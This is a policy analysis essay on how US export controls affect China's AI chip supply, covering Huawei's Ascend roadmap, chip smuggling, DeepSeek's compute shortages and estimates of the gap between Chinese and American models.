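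Kress was standing in for Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales for months. According to Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, Huang lost the job on 12 November after allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Tatlow writes that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after hearing from senior US officials.

Meanwhile, the US government tightened the rules for other countries. The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November applies once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explained that the rule also requires licences, with an exception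 for some American companies, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on to China.

There is evidence for that fear. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. They pointed out that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made, so its figure includes Taiwanese servers that arrive through countries such as Malaysia. Prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server suggest that many of them contain restricted chips, though not all do.

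Bernstein's prediction has partly come true. Domestic chips now have more than half of the Chinese market, though Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Huang has said that Nvidia has "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*. But the H20 ban can't be the only cause of this shift, because the Chinese government later held back a much better Nvidia chip that the US had approved. Huawei also shares the gains with Cambricon, and Deng expected the two companies to dominate the market together in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026).

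### The Ascend 950 in 2026

Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and handles the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's prompt. That stage requires a lot of calculation for each byte of data. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of the year, uses scarce HBM and suits the stage when the model generates its answer.

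| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 | 4.0 |

On paper, Huawei's 950DT has the same bandwidth as the H20 and more than three times its computing power. But it performs about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 has twice the 950DT's bandwidth and is almost seven times as fast in the 4-bit format now common for inference. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT will cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300. At that price, buyers would get as much bandwidth per dollar as with a B300, but less than a third of the computing power.

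The 950 improves on the 910C in only some respects. Huawei reduced the two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably to cope with SMIC's poor yields. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.5, although the 910C figure uses 16-bit operations because that chip doesn't support the 8-bit format. The 910C's figure supports Wang's description of it as competitive, at least against the chips Nvidia could sell in China. Adoption is also clearer now, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025.

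The difference in total output is much larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. To combine speed and number, it converts both totals into the equivalent number of H100s:

$$\frac{\text{Huawei}}{\text{Nvidia}} = \frac{880{,}000}{23{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.8\%$$

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have as much computing power as 600,000 H100s, so they could have added computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the whole year.

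Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it could use only Chinese HBM. This forecast doesn't independently support Wang's view of the memory shortage, because Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts for CXMT, which Wang helped publish.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, judged it better than Nvidia's system in some respects, but it used 2.6 times as much energy per operation. A new system will connect 8,192 chips, too many for Huawei to give every pair a full-speed connection, so performance will depend on how well its software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring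 chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge this.

According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei announced its chip plans for the next three years in September 2025 and accelerated them a year later. It plans to double performance with each generation, so that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, has four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Even if Huawei succeeds, the 970 will only come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

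After that, Huawei plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are smaller and give off less heat, and the first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies in 2028. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, though better software could narrow the gap in practice. Chinese AI companies are helping to improve CANN as they move more work to Ascend chips, but they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

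## Do the controls slow China's frontier AI?

The US government restricts the export of chips to China because of what Chinese laboratories could build with them. In December 2024, Wang argued that the controls can't stop Chinese firms from advancing but do force them onto "costlier, slower, and more challenging paths."

### A delayed shortage

Wang expected the December 2024 rules to affect China's chip industry in late 2025 or 2026 rather than immediately, because Chinese companies already had supplies. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were still training models on Nvidia chips bought before earlier restrictions, Huawei had stocks of Korean memory, and many Chinese chipmakers had spent the year buying extra equipment. Wang expected the country's AI developers to face a "hardware bottleneck" eventually too, but gave no separate date for that.

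The shortage would also encourage China to develop its own memory industry. Chinese accelerator designers that cannot buy foreign memory have to use Chinese memory, which gives its makers a guaranteed market and attracts investment. Wang also expected more government support, and saw early signs of the shift. Several Chinese industry groups had responded to the new rules by warning that American chips were unreliable, and XMC, another Chinese chipmaker, was reportedly stepping up its work on HBM.

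Wang did not estimate how many months the controls would delay Chinese AI, or when replacement would start to outweigh the shortage. His general claim that the controls make China "slower" but "can't stop" it is therefore hard to refute, since it fits both Chinese success and Chinese difficulty, though his predicted date is easier to check.

### What DeepSeek changed

On 20 January 2025, seven weeks after the new rules, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed and that good models no longer required huge numbers of advanced chips.

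Much of the surprise came from DeepSeek's report that training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs about $5.6 million. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, explained in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that this covers only the final training run. It leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of serving users. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, a hedge fund, had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If all of those chips were as fast as the ones used in the reported run, they could have finished it in about 56 hours.

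The efficiency gains were real, and researchers at American universities reproduced some of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and many of DeepSeek's methods reduce the amount of data that chips have to exchange, as one would expect from engineers working with H800s. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first rules were too loose, but weaker evidence about the later ones.

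Chips can remain scarce even as training becomes more efficient. A laboratory that halves the computing power needed for training can make the same model with half its chips, or a better model with all of them. Competition favours the better model. If that model becomes popular, the laboratory also needs chips to serve its users, especially if it is a reasoning model.

Wang emphasised this side of R1, arguing that it and similar Chinese models were causing the rise in demand for H20s. Consistent with this, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent planned to spend about $32 billion between them in 2025, nearly 40% more than the year before.

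DeepSeek soon ran short of computing power itself. It stopped accepting new users for a time after R1's release, blaming cyberattacks, though Allen thought a lack of computing power was far more likely. By June 2025, R1's users had taken up so many H20s that DeepSeek had too few left to train its next model, according to reporting by The Information that SiliconANGLE (2025) summarised. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also said that restricted chips forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. He was speaking five months before Wang's article, so the earlier controls were already making Chinese AI more expensive.

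### Have the controls failed?

*Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure" that had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and Huang later said it had "dropped to zero," according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huang's case is mainly about the long term. He argues that the United States has influence over Chinese developers while they depend on American chips, and loses it for good once they have built a substitute.

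Nvidia wants the sales, but people with no chips to sell have made a similar argument. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell call the controls "at best a short-term palliative." They point to Huawei, which lost access to American technology in 2019 and later sold a phone with 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones. They note that smugglers can easily hide chips, while chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number and hard to maintain without the manufacturer. This suggests that controls on machines would stay effective longer than controls on chips.

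Wang agrees with Huang that restrictions encourage replacement, but also expects them to do China real harm. Nvidia's falling market share doesn't show whether its customers have found good substitutes, because a ban on its products would reduce its share either way. China was also looking for substitutes before the 2022 controls. By 2020, Allen writes, Huawei was preparing to benefit from an order telling government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, describes the campaign to replace Nvidia as "pushed from the top of the system." China's reluctance to admit H200s after Washington had approved them also suggests that the controls aren't its only reason for replacing Nvidia.

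Allen believes the controls can work if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and stops Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. Even then, he considers an American lead of more than a year or two unrealistic. He blames much of the disappointing record on rules that came late and had loopholes. Officials knew by December 2022 that Nvidia's adapted chips undermined the policy, but did not restrict them until October 2023. News of the planned HBM ban leaked in August 2024, which gave Huawei four months to stockpile. SMIC later obtained American tools from Chinese factories that had bought them legally, supposedly to make older kinds of chip.

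Allen also points out that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so a chip that didn't go to China went to another customer, usually an American one. The controls could therefore widen the gap even if Chinese laboratories could replace everything they lost.

Wang and Allen both expect the controls to slow China rather than stop it, and both think stockpiles delay the effect. But Allen thinks the outcome depends on enforcement, while Wang's two ChinaTalk articles don't discuss smuggled accelerators.

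McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, is more confident that the controls already work, based on Huawei's output. He calculated that even if Huawei made two million accelerators in 2026, they would add up to only 4% of the computing power Nvidia produced that year, and that the share would fall to 2% in 2027. Epoch AI later estimated 3.8% for 2026. The controls clearly contributed to this deficit. Huawei had planned to have TSMC make an AI chip for it in 2020, and ASML was preparing to ship EUV machines to China that year, according to Allen's industry sources. US pressure ended both plans.

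Wang agrees with McGuire about the problems at SMIC and in memory, but is less sure they will last. McGuire calls it virtually impossible for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia. Wang warned against underestimating Chinese firms, because CXMT and YMTC had caught up quickly in ordinary memory. McGuire also thought China's refusal to import H20s was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. But nearly a year later, China was still keeping most of its H200s out, which fits better with Wang's expectation that China would make a determined effort to replace foreign chips.

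### The shortage in 2026

Chinese laboratories are still short of chips. In December 2026, Jing Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, discussed why DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot have more money than computing power to spend it on (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*). McGuire noted that DeepSeek had complained of the same problem in a technical paper a year earlier. The shortage Wang predicted is therefore real, though DeepSeek's began before late 2025.

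The chip shortage has not stopped Chinese AI laboratories from working. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, Alvin Graylin calls the scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis." The laboratories want more high-end chips but have reorganised their work around having too few.

Chinese companies can also use more chips than China legally imports. Smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. That is more than three times the 40,000 or so H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China under the new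 licences. Such rentals were generally legal at the time, but US officials suspect that Megaspeed also smuggled chips, which it denies.

McGuire's percentages exclude these chips because they measure what Huawei makes, not what Chinese laboratories can use. The foreign supply also helps explain why the bottleneck Wang describes has been milder than the shortage of Chinese-made memory would suggest. Allen was right to emphasize enforcement so heavily.

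Chinese companies are also replacing foreign chips with domestic ones, by the costly route Wang described. Alibaba has trained smaller models on its own chips since early 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. But Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to make from a blank wafer, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. In early 2025, Allen's sources said that only 20% of SMIC's Ascend dies worked fully, whereas Nvidia had achieved about 41.5% on TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. At those yields, SMIC needs about twice as much silicon as TSMC for each good die of the same size.

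How long the shortage lasts depends on both enforcement and Chinese production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Goujon and Reynolds, 2026) compares a US policy that lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers with one that cuts off rentals, smuggling and H200 sales. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use.

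| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is completely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, the American advantage in these figures would be fivefold, the same as if the US allowed rentals and Chinese production grew slowly. In the meantime, strict enforcement would have given the US a larger lead, 12 times rather than 7 times in 2027. Huang's objection would matter more after 2030, when China would have a strong chip industry of its own and the United States would have less to withhold.

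### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on the measure. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. DeepSeek's own paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In September, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported a Mozilla estimate of four months for models that anyone can download.

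Other estimates compare the scores of US and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. State of AI reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had effectively closed.

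A shrinking percentage gap in test scores doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese models are fewer months behind. Suppose the best American model scores 70 out of 100 on a test and the best Chinese one scores 60. If they later score 95 and 92, the gap has fallen from 14% to 3%, but the Chinese model may still be eight months behind, because scores get closer together as they near the 100-point limit. The comparisons also cover only released models, so they miss any lead that American laboratories hold in unreleased ones.

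A lag of a few months may seem too small if the United States has several times as much computing power. But AI improves so fast that even a large disadvantage translates into a short delay. Epoch AI estimates, which Allen cites, put annual growth at 4.6 times for computing resources and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms, or 13.8 times combined. If Chinese laboratories had equally good methods but one-sixth of the computing power, the lag *t*, in years, would be:

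$$13.8^{t} = 6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 13.8} \approx 0.68$$

That is about eight months, and doubling the American advantage to 12 times would add only three more. The match with CAISI's figure is partly luck, because national totals don't measure how many chips each laboratory uses for its best model, and the growth rates may have changed. The calculation still shows that McGuire's large ratios can be correct even if the gap between models is narrow.

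The eight-month lag doesn't show how much the controls slowed China, because that depends on how good Chinese models would have been without them. The controls caused the whole lag if China would otherwise have drawn level, and none of it if China would have been eight months behind anyway. Allen thinks China might even have been ahead, because before the controls its leading firms published nearly as many highly cited papers as American firms and spent nearly as much on data centres.

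Chinese laboratories can also narrow the gap without getting more chips, for example by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but that analysts say this isn't the only explanation for the companies' progress. Early DeepSeek models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, which Allen considers strong evidence of distillation. CFR suggests, however, that American companies may be pulling ahead by using AI to develop their next models. Either development would change the gap even if the controls stayed the same.

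Test scores also don't measure how many people a laboratory can serve. Wang's argument about reasoning models is largely about this capacity, because each additional user takes up chips. A Chinese model could match an American one on every test even if its developer had too few chips to serve all its customers.

Individual delays are more informative when they can be traced to a lack of chips. DeepSeek's R2 is the best example, because a training run on Huawei's chips failed and H20s were reportedly in short supply. But the Chinese government was already encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, so the controls may not have been the only reason DeepSeek tried Huawei's first.
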